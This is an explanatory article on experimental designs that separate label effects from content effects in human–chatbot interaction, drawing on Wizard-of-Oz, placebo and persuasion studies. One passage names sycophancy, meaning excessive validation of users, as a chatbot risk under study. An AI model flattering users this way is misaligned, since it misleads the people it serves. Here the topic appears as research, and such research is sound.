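# Separating the effect of believing one talks to an AI from the effect of what the AI says

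## What are the two effects, and why separate them?

When people talk with a chatbot, both what it writes and their belief that a machine is writing it can change what they feel, reveal, believe or do. Everyday use doesn't separate these effects, because someone who opens a chatbot usually gets an AI's words and knows that an AI produced them. Researchers separate them with experiments that vary either the words or the belief while holding the other constant.

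Suppose several people who have just lost their jobs describe it in a chat window, and all get the same reply: "That sounds exhausting, and it makes sense that you feel let down." The experimenter tells some of them that another volunteer wrote it and the others that an AI did. If those who think a volunteer wrote it feel more comforted on average, the wording cannot explain the difference. The experimenter could instead tell everyone that an AI is replying, but send half of them the sympathetic sentence and the other half a brisk list of job sites, so that any difference in comfort comes from the words.

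The *source* is who or what produced the words, a human or an AI. The *label* is what participants are told about the source, and it may be false. Their *belief* is what they think the source is, which may differ from the label. For example, a participant can read "written by a volunteer" and suspect a bot. The *content* is the words themselves. A *label effect* is the difference in an outcome caused by changing the label while the source stays the same, and a *content effect* is the difference caused by changing the words while the label stays the same.

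The two effects can also depend on each other. Suppose readers rate their comfort from 1 to 7. The sympathetic reply averages 6 under the human label and 5 under the AI label, while the list of job sites averages 3 under both. The content effect is then 3 points under the human label and 2 under the AI label. This 1-point difference is the *interaction*. It arises in this example because the AI label makes the sympathetic reply less comforting but doesn't change the rating of the list.

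### Why the difference matters in practice

Much of the worry about chatbots concerns three risks. *Sycophancy* is excessive agreement with, or validation of, the user. *Overreliance* is following an AI's advice when the advice is wrong. *Emotional attachment* is a bond with a chatbot, which becomes a worry when the user starts to depend on it. Each could result from what the AI says or from the user's belief that they are talking to an AI. A user may enjoy a chatbot's praise because it is well chosen, or because they think a machine has no motive to flatter. A person may accept a wrong medical answer because it reads well, or because they assume that computers get facts right. A lonely user may return to a companion app every night for its warm replies, or for the relief of confiding in something they believe cannot judge them.

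The two effects call for different remedies. A legislature can require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and a designer can put a reminder on the screen. Both measures work only by changing what users believe or reminding them of it. If the harm comes from what the AI says, the developer has to change what the model writes. If people follow bad advice just as readily whether it is labeled as coming from an AI or a human, there is little reason to expect a notice to help much.

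A simple comparison of chatbots with people can hide the two effects. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. It found that customers may be sceptical of automated agents but value their performance. That looks like a label effect and a content effect working in opposite directions. A company that only compared satisfaction with its chatbot against satisfaction with its staff would see the net result of the two, and would not know which one to work on.

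### Hidden humans, then hidden machines

The question is about as old as the chatbot. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described a program at MIT that held typed conversations. It scanned each of the user's sentences for a keyword, cut the sentence up with a template and put the pieces into a stock phrase. A template that picks out "you" and "me" turns "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". The largest dictionary anyone had tried held about 50 keywords.

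Weizenbaum had ELIZA's best-known script imitate a psychotherapist because patients assume that a psychiatrist has a purpose even for replies that show no knowledge. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. ELIZA's replies had little content, but its users also believed there was a purpose behind them, and Weizenbaum held that the users themselves supplied the knowledge and insight they found in the program.

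In the same paper, Weizenbaum sketched experiments on that belief. Subjects would think that a human was typing the responses at a similar machine in another room, and the experimenter would degrade the program step by step to find the point at which they stopped believing this. Weizenbaum asked what part the initial instruction played, and what subjects would come to believe about their partner if they were told it was a machine. Some people had already been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

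In the early 1980s researchers reversed the deception. They wanted to know how people would use software that nobody could yet build, so they had a hidden person do its work. Gould, Conti and Hovanyecz (1983), in *Composing letters with a simulated listening typewriter*, studied a machine that would display an author's words as the author spoke them. Speech recognition was not good enough, so a human typed the words instead. *Experiments with a Full Speed Speech Driven Word Processor*, by Murray, Arnott and colleagues, describes the arrangement as a concealed skilled typist acting as the speech recogniser. A partial replication, *Listening typewriter simulation studies*, replaced the ordinary keyboard with a machine shorthand system. The equipment matters because a simulated machine can be no faster than the person operating it.

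The fullest early account of the method is by Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*. Kelley was building a calendar program that would accept plain English from people with little or no experience of computers, among them a Jesuit priest and a symphony conductor. The work had six steps:

1. Interview 23 business professionals about how they kept their appointments.
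2. Write the database functions.
3. Simulate the whole system by hand, with no language processing in place at all.
4. Build a first language processor from the sentences people had typed.
5. Run 15 participants on the half-working program, stepping in secretly whenever it failed and enlarging its dictionaries after each session.
6. Test the result on six new people with no human help.

Kelley told participants that he would sit next door, loosely following a printout, and that they could call him on an intercom with questions. He did not tell them that he could intercept their messages, or that a second terminal showed him every keystroke. By the end, the program handled 86 to 97 percent of requests correctly, depending on how strictly one counts.

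Kelley called this the OZ paradigm, and it became known as the *Wizard-of-Oz experiment*, a study in which a hidden human plays the part of a machine. The name apparently arose in a seminar at Johns Hopkins, when someone asked what would happen if a participant saw the experimenter and Kelley answered that it would be like what happened to Dorothy.

Kelley's purpose was engineering, and everyone in the study thought they were typing to a computer while a program gradually replaced the human who answered them. An experiment on label effects instead needs to keep the source the same and change only the label. For example, a hidden human can chat with some participants openly as a person and with others as a supposed machine.

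The reverse form of the experiment presents a machine as a human. For decades, no program could pass as human for long in free conversation, so researchers used fixed material. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) had participants answer an interviewer whose speech was pre-recorded, and led them to believe it was either a human or an intelligent computer. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) summarises the results. Participants smiled more and filled more silences when they thought the interviewer was human, but their ratings of the interviewer and their own emotional state did not differ. Researchers no longer need a recording, because a language model can answer whatever a participant types, and they can label its answers as coming from a human or an AI.

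### Three theories of what the label does

The best-known theory is called "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers "mindlessly", meaning that a social cue set off a habitual response before they considered whether it made sense. People rated a computer more favorably when that computer asked for the rating than when another one did, much as they would to spare a person's feelings. They judged a female-voiced computer more competent on love and relationships, and a male-voiced one more competent on technology. Participants denied doing any of this. The proposed explanation is that human brains evolved when only humans behaved socially, so language and turn-taking still trigger social responses.

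If that is right, the sympathetic reply about the lost job should comfort readers about equally under either label, because the cues in it are the same and readers respond to them without first considering whether a machine wrote it.

One objection was that people might be responding to the programmer behind the machine. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants the same interaction, but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, as did the groups in a second study that replaced the programmer with an imagined person elsewhere on the network. Sundar and Nass concluded that people treat the computer itself as the source. But the result also counts against the strongest reading of the theory, because changing the label altered the response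 even though the interaction was the same.

The *threshold model of social influence*, which Blascovich, Loomis and colleagues (2002) proposed for virtual environments, gives belief a much larger role. In this model, a virtual character influences people once they feel that they are in meaningful communication with someone. That feeling depends on how far people take the character to represent a real human (called its "agency" in this literature) and how realistically it behaves. A character that people believe is human passes the threshold even if it behaves crudely, but one they believe is a computer program must behave realistically enough to make up for its lower agency.

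So the model predicts an interaction between the label and how lifelike the message is. A clumsy message of sympathy should still do some good if the reader thinks a person sent it, but almost none if the reader thinks a program did. As the program's messages become more lifelike, the label should matter less.

Von der Pütten and colleagues tested the two theories against each other. Participants talked about themselves to a virtual listener, which some believed a person controlled and others believed was autonomous. In both groups, the listener either gave listening feedback or did nothing. The feedback changed how participants judged the listener and behaved towards it, while the belief made hardly any difference to either. This favours Nass and Moon's theory, with the amendment that any social cue gets some response and more cues get a stronger one. However, the content in this experiment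 was a listener's reactions, which are very different from a chatbot's paragraph of advice, so the result may not extend to such advice. Von der Pütten and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on persuasion with a different result. People in that experiment felt more strongly that they were in someone's company when they believed a human was present and also when the character behaved more realistically, but the two factors did not interact as the threshold model requires.

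Both theories use a human partner as the standard and measure how closely a machine matches it. The *machine heuristic* can instead favor the machine. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, define it as a rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. In their experiment, 160 people making airline reservations revealed their credit card details more readily to a machine agent than to a human one. According to Penn State, where Sundar works, the type of agent made no difference to people who did not hold the rule of thumb. Those who do hold it may believe that machines do not gossip and have no intention of exploiting their private information.

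The same habit of mind can also lead people to judge a machine unfavourably. Some people assume machines are precise, and others assume they cannot make subtle, subjective judgements. The AI label might therefore help when a user is deciding whether to confess something embarrassing and hurt when the user wants to feel understood, even within one conversation. If this theory is right, we should not expect the label to have the same effect on every outcome.

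### The evidence before language models

*Avatars Versus Agents* (Fox, Ahn and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments to measure how much a virtual figure's social influence changes when people believe that a human controls it (an "avatar") rather than that a computer does (an "agent"). *Avatars and Computer-Mediated Communication* (Fox, 2018) still drew on both theories.

A later analysis suggests why both survived. Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and colleagues (2023) pooled 20 studies in immersive virtual reality, with 911 participants, and analysed different kinds of response separately. They measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. Believing that a human controlled the figure raised social presence, the sense of being with someone, by 0.65 and improved people's evaluation of the figure by 0.30, but had no detectable effect on how they behaved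 towards it. They interpret this as a split between deliberate responses, which depend on belief, and automatic ones, which do not.

Aharoni and Fridlund found nearly the reverse of this split. Participants smiled more at an interviewer they believed was human, but their ratings did not change. The virtual-reality experiments were also small, averaging about 46 people each, so they may have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

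Both analyses concern virtual figures, and the studies that Fox and colleagues pooled all predate chatbots that can sustain an open-ended conversation. If the threshold model is right, any label effects in such studies should have shrunk since then, because the words have become much more lifelike. The machine heuristic gives no such reason to expect smaller effects, since people could keep the same presumption about machines in general however well the machines write.

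## How can an experiment separate them?

A person can read a reply for the first time only once, either believing that a human wrote it or believing that an AI did. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to conditions and compare the group averages. Common designs vary widely in what else differs between the groups, and this affects what the comparison measures.

### Notation and an invented example

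Let Y(b, m) be the average outcome, for example a comfort rating, among people who hold belief b about their partner and receive messages m. The belief is H if they think the partner is a human and A if they think it is an AI. The messages are h if a human wrote them and a if an AI did. So Y(A, h) is the comfort of people who read a human's words and think an AI wrote them. If participants believe the label, which experimenters have to check, then:

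- the label effect for messages m is Y(A, m) − Y(H, m)
- the content effect under belief b is Y(b, a) − Y(b, h)
- the interaction is [Y(A, a) − Y(A, h)] − [Y(H, a) − Y(H, h)]

Suppose volunteers and an AI both write replies to people who have lost their jobs, and an experimenter presents each set of replies under both labels, "human" and "AI". The comfort ratings below, on a scale from 0 to 100, are invented.

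| | Human label | AI label | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' replies | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| AI's replies | 72 | 56 | −16 |
| Content effect | +12 | +4 | Interaction: −8 |

On average, the AI label lowers the score by 12 points and the AI's wording raises it by 8. The interaction is −8, whether one subtracts the two content effects (4 − 12) or the two label effects (−16 − (−8)). The AI writes more comforting replies than the volunteers, but the AI label lowers the scores of its replies twice as much as those of the volunteers' replies.

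Suppose the experimenter had compared only human volunteers labeled as human with a chatbot labeled as AI. The difference would be Y(A, a) − Y(H, h) = 56 − 60 = −4. This apparent small disadvantage for the AI is the sum of the average label effect (−12) and the average content effect (+8).

Such comparisons often mix in other differences too. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots with human persuaders, but the human persuasion came as a three-minute video, so the format changed along with the speaker and the words. The comparison can still help a campaign choose between a video and a chatbot, though it cannot explain why one works better. In another arm of the study, the AI identified itself as human. Comparing that arm with the one in which it identified itself as an AI comes much closer to measuring the effect of the label.

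### The same text under different labels

The simplest way to isolate the label is to write the text in advance and change only the stated author. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Every group read AI-written text, so a difference between the first two groups can only come from the label. The third group's results are harder to interpret because its members guess the author themselves.

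This design fills one row of the table. It yields Y(A, a) − Y(H, a) but does not show how a human's text would have done or whether the label would have mattered as much for that text. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier labeling studies, most of which used only human-made material and so could not estimate any effect of the actual source.

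The size of a label's effect can also depend on what else participants think they are seeing. The same paper describes an experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues labeled identical human-written Airbnb profiles as written by a human or an AI. The AI label lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. An experiment that shows every participant both labels may therefore find an effect that would not appear if each participant saw only one.

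### Crossing source and label

A two-by-two experiment tests all four combinations of a message's actual source and its presumed source, each either AI or human. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, labeled answers to patients' questions from a chatbot and from real physicians as coming from either a chatbot or a physician. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) also separated actual from presumed source. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, crossed the two factors in what looked to participants like a live exchange.

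Only this design gives the interaction, but its content effect comes from comparing particular texts, which differ in length, warmth, vocabulary and much else. The experiment can show that the AI's texts did better without showing which property was responsible. It may also rest on few texts. Kleinert and colleagues had hundreds of participants but only six human partners and six AI-generated characters, all from one model, PaLM 2, which they had told to answer as invented students. Recruiting more participants would make the comparison between those twelve partners more precise, but it wouldn't show whether other people and other models would compare in the same way.

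### What alcohol researchers had already worked out

Psychologists who study alcohol faced the same problem decades earlier. A drink affects people through its chemistry and through their belief that it contains alcohol. In the *balanced placebo design*, some people get alcohol and others do not, and the experimenter tells half of each group that their drink contains alcohol and the other half that it does not.

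Marlatt, Demming and Reid made landmark use of this design in 1973. Most experts then assumed that alcoholics lose control because of an automatic physical reaction to ethanol, according to Miller's *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics* (1995). Marlatt and colleagues gave people either vodka and tonic or plain tonic in a supposed taste test and measured how much they drank. People who thought their drink contained vodka drank more, and whether it actually did made no significant difference.

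This design can test an assumption behind ordinary placebo-controlled trials, which subtract the placebo group's improvement from the treatment group's and attribute the rest to the drug. *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains that if a drug works differently when people know they are taking it, the subtraction overstates or understates its effect. A chatbot study would make the same mistake if it measured how good an AI's replies are under a human label, measured the average effect of an AI label elsewhere, and added the two. In the invented table, the AI's replies score 12 points higher than the volunteers' when both are labeled human. Adding the label effect on the volunteers' replies (−8) predicts that the AI's replies, labeled as AI, will score 4 points higher than the volunteers' replies, labeled as human, but they score 4 points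 lower.

Alcohol researchers also learned that a false label needs a lot of staging to be believable. In *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches*, the placebo drinkers watched the experimenter mix their juice with water from a vodka bottle. Out of sight, the researchers had misted the drinks with alcohol and floated 2 ml on top for the smell and taste.

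Two of the four cells require lying to participants, a problem that *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect* discusses at length. Some researchers drop a cell for this reason. *The effect of alcohol and placebo on post-error adjustments*, for example, had no group that drank alcohol while believing it was alcohol-free. Three cells are enough to estimate one label effect and one content effect, but they cannot show whether the two interact. In chatbot research, the deceived participants are told that an AI is human or that a human is an AI. Researchers limit this deception in various ways. Kleinert and colleagues, for example, emailed participants the truth two weeks after data collection ended.

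A simpler version gives everybody the placebo and varies only what they are told. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* calls this the "half" design and describes it as the most common one in current placebo research. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) used a similar approach in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. People solved word puzzles, sometimes with the supposed support of an adaptive AI. No AI ever helped, and the puzzles were equally difficult throughout. People who believed in the AI expected to do better, and still expected it after they had finished. Higher expectations were correlated with more solved puzzles, but people who are good at puzzles may simply expect more of themselves.

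A follow-up, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), found that participants still did better and responded faster when the researchers had told them to expect poor performance from a sham AI. These experiments isolate the effect of the label because the sham AI produces no words. For the same reason, they cannot show how a label affects the way people receive real advice or sympathy.

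The comparison with alcohol is imperfect because a user's belief can affect what they write, and therefore how the chatbot replies, while a drinker's belief does not change the drink.

### Labels in live conversation

Prewritten text is a poor substitute for a chatbot if the effects of interest depend on back-and-forth conversation, so several research teams had people talk to the same model under different labels. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had 955 people discuss a doubtful belief of their own with GPT-4o, which tried to argue them out of it over two rounds. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". The "expert" label changes two things, since an expert is knowledgeable and, implicitly, human.

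Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used the same basic design for beliefs about COVID-19, with a more elaborate deception. The human label described the chatbot as a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training, so that no single occupation could explain the result. The chatbot replied after artificial delays, made occasional spelling mistakes and was available only during office hours. A second copy of the model rewrote its answers in a more human tone. The researchers used this rewriting under both labels so that the two groups would not receive different wording. As a result, the AI-labeled chatbot wrote less politely than people expect of an AI, and Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that the surprise might explain part of their label effect.

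Live deception can also unbalance the groups. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, 47.5 percent of participants dropped out under the expert label and 42.7 percent under the AI label. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the people who remain in each may differ. The team reran the analysis assuming that the conversation had changed nothing for anyone who left, and reached the same conclusion about the label.

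The older way to hold the source constant is to adapt the Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden human poses as a machine. A confederate of the experimenter writes to all the participants but poses as a chatbot for only half of them. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* mentions an experiment of this type, in which people opened up emotionally for 25 minutes to a partner that some believed was a human and others believed was an AI. A confederate who knows which label a participant saw may write differently, so the experimenter should hide the label from the confederate.

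Studies with a hidden human measure the label's effect for human-written messages, while studies with a single model measure it for model-written ones. In the invented table, the first would find −8 and the second −16. Both results would be correct, and the difference between them is the interaction between the label and the source of the messages. This is one reason to be cautious about treating older Wizard-of-Oz results as estimates for today's chatbots.

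Comparing an AI banner with no banner measures the effect of the notice, which can differ from the effect of believing one is talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults chatted with a bot that argued for a policy. One group saw a card and a permanent banner saying that their chat partner was an AI, another saw neither, and a third saw both along with the bot's instructions to persuade them. Afterwards, 98 to 99 percent of each group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. The banner therefore hardly changed anyone's belief, so the comparison cannot estimate Y(A, a) − Y(H, a). It estimates the effect of the notice on people who mostly believed they were talking to an AI anyway, which may be more useful to a regulator.

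### How belief changes the conversation itself

Changing only the label, "volunteer" or "AI", can also change the content people receive, because it can affect what they write. For example, two people who have lost their jobs might talk to the same model. One thinks it is a volunteer and writes three sentences about not having told the family yet. The other thinks it is an AI and types "lost job what now". The model answers the first with sympathy and a question about the family, and the second with a list of steps.

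There is good evidence that people write differently depending on what they believe about their partner. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, participants under the AI label used about five fewer distinct words. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that people write shorter, blunter and less formal messages to AI assistants than to humans, although the actual partner differed there as well as the belief. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept group assignments from their chatbot's server, yet participants who had seen the instructions to persuade wrote 3.4 messages on average, against 3.0 for those given no notice, and 15.5 percent of them voiced explicit disagreement, against 7.1 percent. The label can therefore affect a chatbot's replies indirectly, by changing what participants write to it.

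To separate the two routes, let M(b) be the messages a person would receive in a live conversation while holding belief b. The total effect of believing that the partner is an AI is

Y(A, M(A)) − Y(H, M(H)).

It splits into a direct part, in which only the belief changes, and a part that runs through the transcript:

- direct part: Y(A, M(H)) − Y(H, M(H))
- transcript part: Y(A, M(A)) − Y(A, M(H))

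The direct effect and the effect through the transcript add up to the total effect because Y(A, M(H)) cancels. As an invented example, suppose comfort is 70 when people believe their partner is human and have the conversation that belief produces. It would be 64 if they had that same conversation but believed their partner was an AI, and it is 60 when they believe their partner is an AI and have the conversation that belief produces. The total effect is −10, of which −6 is direct and −4 comes through the transcript.

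The 64 is a problem because observing it would require a person who believes the partner is an AI and yet has the conversation they would have had with a supposed human. *Defining and estimating causal direct and indirect effects* (2015) calls such quantities "cross-worlds" because they combine one state of the world with the consequences of another. The split is also not unique, since one could hold the transcript at M(A) instead of M(H). *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) explains that this gives a second direct effect with its own matching indirect effect. The two versions differ whenever the label matters more for some conversations than for others.

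Prewritten replies avoid the problem by giving everyone the same m, whatever they write. The result is a *controlled direct effect*, Y(A, m) − Y(H, m), which can differ for each m and has no matching indirect effect. Subtracting the label effect in a prewritten study from the label effect in a live one therefore does not reliably give the part that works through the transcript. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) warns that such a difference can be non-zero even when the treatment does not affect the intermediate step. In a chatbot study, this could happen if the label never changed what the model wrote but mattered less for the prewritten replies than for the live ones.

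Kleinert and colleagues' experiment shows how prewritten replies limit realism. Participants and their supposed partner took turns answering a fixed list of personal questions. To make the exchange seem live, the researchers put participants in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds, added random delays of 3 to 10 seconds after most answers, and ran the study only between 4 and 9 pm. Because the replies were reused across participants, none referred to anything a participant had said. The partner therefore could not ask a follow-up question or react to a confession, which is a large part of what people use chatbots for.

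Even with fixed replies, participants can still write differently depending on the label. They wrote about 182 words under the AI label and 198 under the human label, although the replies came from the same fixed sets. If writing more about oneself makes a person feel closer to the partner, the measured label effect includes that too. The effect is direct only in the sense that it does not pass through the partner's words.

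As a compromise, the experimenter can record real conversations with participants who were told they were talking to a human, then show each transcript to new participants under both labels. The messages fit together as a conversation, and their mix is the one the human label produced. But the new participants read replies to someone else's troubles, so the method is better for studying how people judge a conversation than for studying confiding or attachment.

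A live study can instead record the transcripts and adjust for them statistically. This keeps the realism but loses the protection of random assignment, because how much people talk is not randomly assigned. A talkative person may differ from a terse one in loneliness, mood or liking for AI, and any of these could affect the outcome. A designer who wants to know what a label will do in an actual product may not need to separate the effects, since users will experience the total effect.

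### Why interactions need so many participants

Whether the label matters more for some messages than for others is a question about the interaction, and interactions are expensive to estimate. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Take N participants, spread evenly over four cells, with standard deviation σ within each cell. A main effect, such as the average label effect, compares one half of the participants with the other half. Its standard error is

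√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is a difference of differences between four quarters, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of participants, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect requires four times as many participants, and detecting an interaction half as large requires sixteen times as many.

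Suppose σ is 25 points in the invented comfort table. To have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero. This requires about 136 participants in total for the average label effect of 12 points, about 306 for the average content effect of 8 points, and about 1,225 for the interaction, which is also 8 points.

The required sample size also depends on the pattern of the four averages. If the AI's wording gained 12 points under the human label and nothing under the AI label, the average content effect would be 6 and the interaction 12, and detecting either would require the same sample size. The interaction is much harder to detect when the AI label only weakens the content effect. According to the methods blog Data Colada, if a two-group study needs 100 people to detect an effect, a two-by-two study needs 800 to show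 that a second factor reduces it by 70 percent.

Few chatbot experiments are that large. The two-by-two study by Kleinert and colleagues had 334 participants, which gives the interaction a standard error of about 0.22 standard deviations. The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction only if the true interaction was at least about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. In smaller studies, the estimates that reach significance are also exaggerated. Gelman shows that a study with 80 percent power for a main effect has only 10 percent power for an interaction half that size, and that the interaction estimates that reach significance are on average more than three times the true size.

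Researchers often make this worse by concluding that the AI's advantage depends on the label because its replies beat the humans' significantly under the human label but not under the AI label. A moderately sized study could easily produce this pattern with the invented gains of 12 and 4 points. It could do so just as easily if the true gain were 8 points under both labels, because chance alone can make one estimate significant and the other not. Supporting the conclusion requires a test of the difference between the two gains.

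### How to show that a label makes little difference

Many label studies report no significant effect. But a small study can miss a large effect, and Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, notes that researchers often wrongly take a nonsignificant result to mean there is no effect. No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an *equivalence test* can show that it is smaller than a limit fixed in advance.

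The usual procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect at or below the lower limit and the other to rule out an effect at or above the upper limit. If both tests are significant at the 5 percent level, the researcher can treat the effect as too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set their limits at 3.7 points either way on a 100-point attitude scale. They estimated that the AI banner changed the bot's persuasive effect by 0.06 points, with a 90 percent interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval lies within the limits, so the test succeeded. Without a banner, the bot moved people by 12.6 points. The test could have succeeded even if the banner had removed almost three tenths of that shift, but the interval rules out a reduction of more than about a sixth.

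The conclusion depends on the choice of limits, which are best justified by something outside the data. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain, where patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal" once they improve by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale. Research on chatbot labels has no such benchmark yet. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's limit corresponds to about 0.15 standard deviations, whereas Kleinert and colleagues used 0.35 when they compared human and AI partners. An effect of 0.25 would therefore count as meaningful under the first limit but negligible under the second.

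Boissin and colleagues instead used a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. It strongly favored a model with no terms for the label or the chatbot's writing style. This is evidence against an effect, but unlike an equivalence test, it doesn't put a limit on how large any effect could be.

### Ratings and behavior

A label can change one outcome without changing another, and averaging the outcomes would hide this difference. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* put different labels on the same medical advice. People rated the advice as more empathic and more reliable when they thought a human had written it without AI, but their ratings of how comprehensible it was did not change.

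Ratings can even conflict with behavior. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports one such case. An experimenter who collected only ratings would wrongly predict that people will go to the AI for sympathy. Ratings are also hard to compare across labels, because someone who gives a chatbot 5 out of 7 for warmth may mean "warm for a machine", and the same score would then stand for a different feeling under the human label. Measuring behavior, such as whether people follow a piece of advice, reveal a secret or come back the next day, avoids that ambiguity.

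But a behavioral measure has to leave room for people to differ. Kleinert and colleagues had participants play a game for real money in which giving the partner more signals more trust. Nearly half of them (47.4 percent) gave the maximum, so the game could not measure any trust beyond that, and the researchers dropped it from the analysis. Their conclusions about closeness therefore rest on participants' own reports, and the only behavioral indication is the length of their messages.

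## Did the participants believe what they were told?

The formulas for the label effect assumed that participants believe the label, but a label can fail to convince them. Someone who reads "a volunteer wrote this" may notice that 200 faultless words arrived in two seconds and conclude that a program wrote them.

A researcher who labels a conversation partner as an AI or a human wants to vary what participants believe, but controls only the words on the screen. *Standards for Experimental Research* (2021) gives an example of an experiment without this problem, a study of whether long messages persuade better than short ones. If one message has twice as many words as the other, the researcher has varied length, whether or not readers notice. To see how well a label worked, researchers can use a *manipulation check*, a question that tests whether participants noticed and believed the label.

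A null result is hard to interpret without a manipulation check. *Beyond the Assigned Label* tested identity labels on a mental health chatbot and found no significant differences in perceived empathy, satisfaction or the impact of the session. The study had no explicit manipulation check, so the result could mean either that the label made no difference or that participants did not believe it.

### From the effect of a label to the effect of a belief

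Comparing everyone who got one label with everyone who got the other measures the effect of assigning the label. If some people disbelieve their label, this comparison usually understates the effect of believing it.

Suppose an experimenter shows the same AI-written replies under both labels. Under the AI label, 95 percent of participants think an AI wrote them. Under the human label, 35 percent still think so. The label has therefore shifted belief by 60 percentage points. Average comfort is 60 under the AI label and 66 under the human label, a label effect of −6. If the label works only by changing belief, those 6 points must all come from the 60 percent of people whose belief it changed. For them, the average effect is

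−6 / 0.60 = −10.

The *instrumental-variable estimate* is the label's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on belief. It requires that the label be randomly assigned and that it shift belief. It also assumes that no participant would believe they were talking to a human if told it was an AI, and to an AI if told it was a human.

The most doubtful assumption is that the label affects the outcome only by changing whether participants believe their partner is human. The "expert" label that Boissin and colleagues used violates this assumption, so dividing the label's effect by the shift in belief would attribute some of the effect of perceived expertise to believing the partner is human.

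Even when the assumptions hold, the −10 applies only to the people whose belief the label changes. In the example, 35 percent think an AI wrote the replies whatever the label says, and 5 percent always think a human did. The experiment cannot show how people in either group would feel if they believed otherwise.

Belief also comes in degrees. A participant might be 55 percent sure they are talking to an AI under one label and 95 percent sure under the other, and answer "AI" both times. If the added certainty makes the reply less comforting, the label effect includes that loss, but the measured shift in belief leaves out the added certainty, so the estimated effect of belief is too large. Asking participants how sure they are reduces this problem.

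The method fails when the label barely changes belief, as in the British banner study, where 98 percent of people without a notice already knew they faced an AI. Suppose 500 people see a notice and 500 do not, and belief rises from 98 to 99 percent. The notice changes comfort by −0.5 points, with a standard error of 1. Dividing by the 0.01 rise in belief gives an estimated effect of −50 points. The 95 percent interval for the notice, about −2.5 to 1.5, becomes −250 to 150, wider than the 100-point scale. The rise in belief has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so the true rise might be zero, in which case the ratio has no meaning.

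A larger sample would narrow these intervals but would not correct for other effects of the notice. If the notice irritates people enough to lower comfort by 0.3 points, the division turns that into a 30-point error.

### The trouble with dropping people who disbelieved

Many researchers instead drop the participants who fail the manipulation check. *A note on dropping experimental subjects who fail a manipulation check* (Aronow, Baron and Pinson, 2019) shows that this can cause serious bias, because the label affects who fails.

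Suppose the label has no effect on comfort. Under each label, half the participants find the replies natural and rate their comfort at 70, while the other half find them canned and rate it at 50, so both groups average 60. Everyone believes the AI label, but under the human label, half of those who find the replies canned say they suspected a bot. If the researcher excludes them, the human-label average rises to 63.3, and the AI label falsely appears to reduce comfort by 3.3 points.

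Excluding participants who disbelieved the label can bias the comparison even if equal numbers are excluded under each label. Those who disbelieved the "human" label may be the ones who found the replies stilted, while those who disbelieved the "AI" label may be the ones who found them too warm for a machine. Excluding both groups would then raise the average rating under the human label and lower it under the AI label.

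Regrouping people by what they believed rather than by their label has a similar flaw, because their beliefs were not randomly assigned. It is safer to report how many people believed each label and to keep everyone in the analysis except those excluded for answers they gave before seeing the label.

The check can also create the doubt it is supposed to measure. Asking "Was your partner a human or an AI?" suggests to participants that either is possible. If the question comes before the comfort rating, it can weaken their belief in the label. If it comes afterwards, participants who felt comforted may infer from that feeling that their partner was human. Researchers can first ask participants to describe their partner in their own words, and put the direct question last. They can also ask a random subset the direct question before the rating, to see whether it changes the ratings.

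### What people believe when nobody tells them

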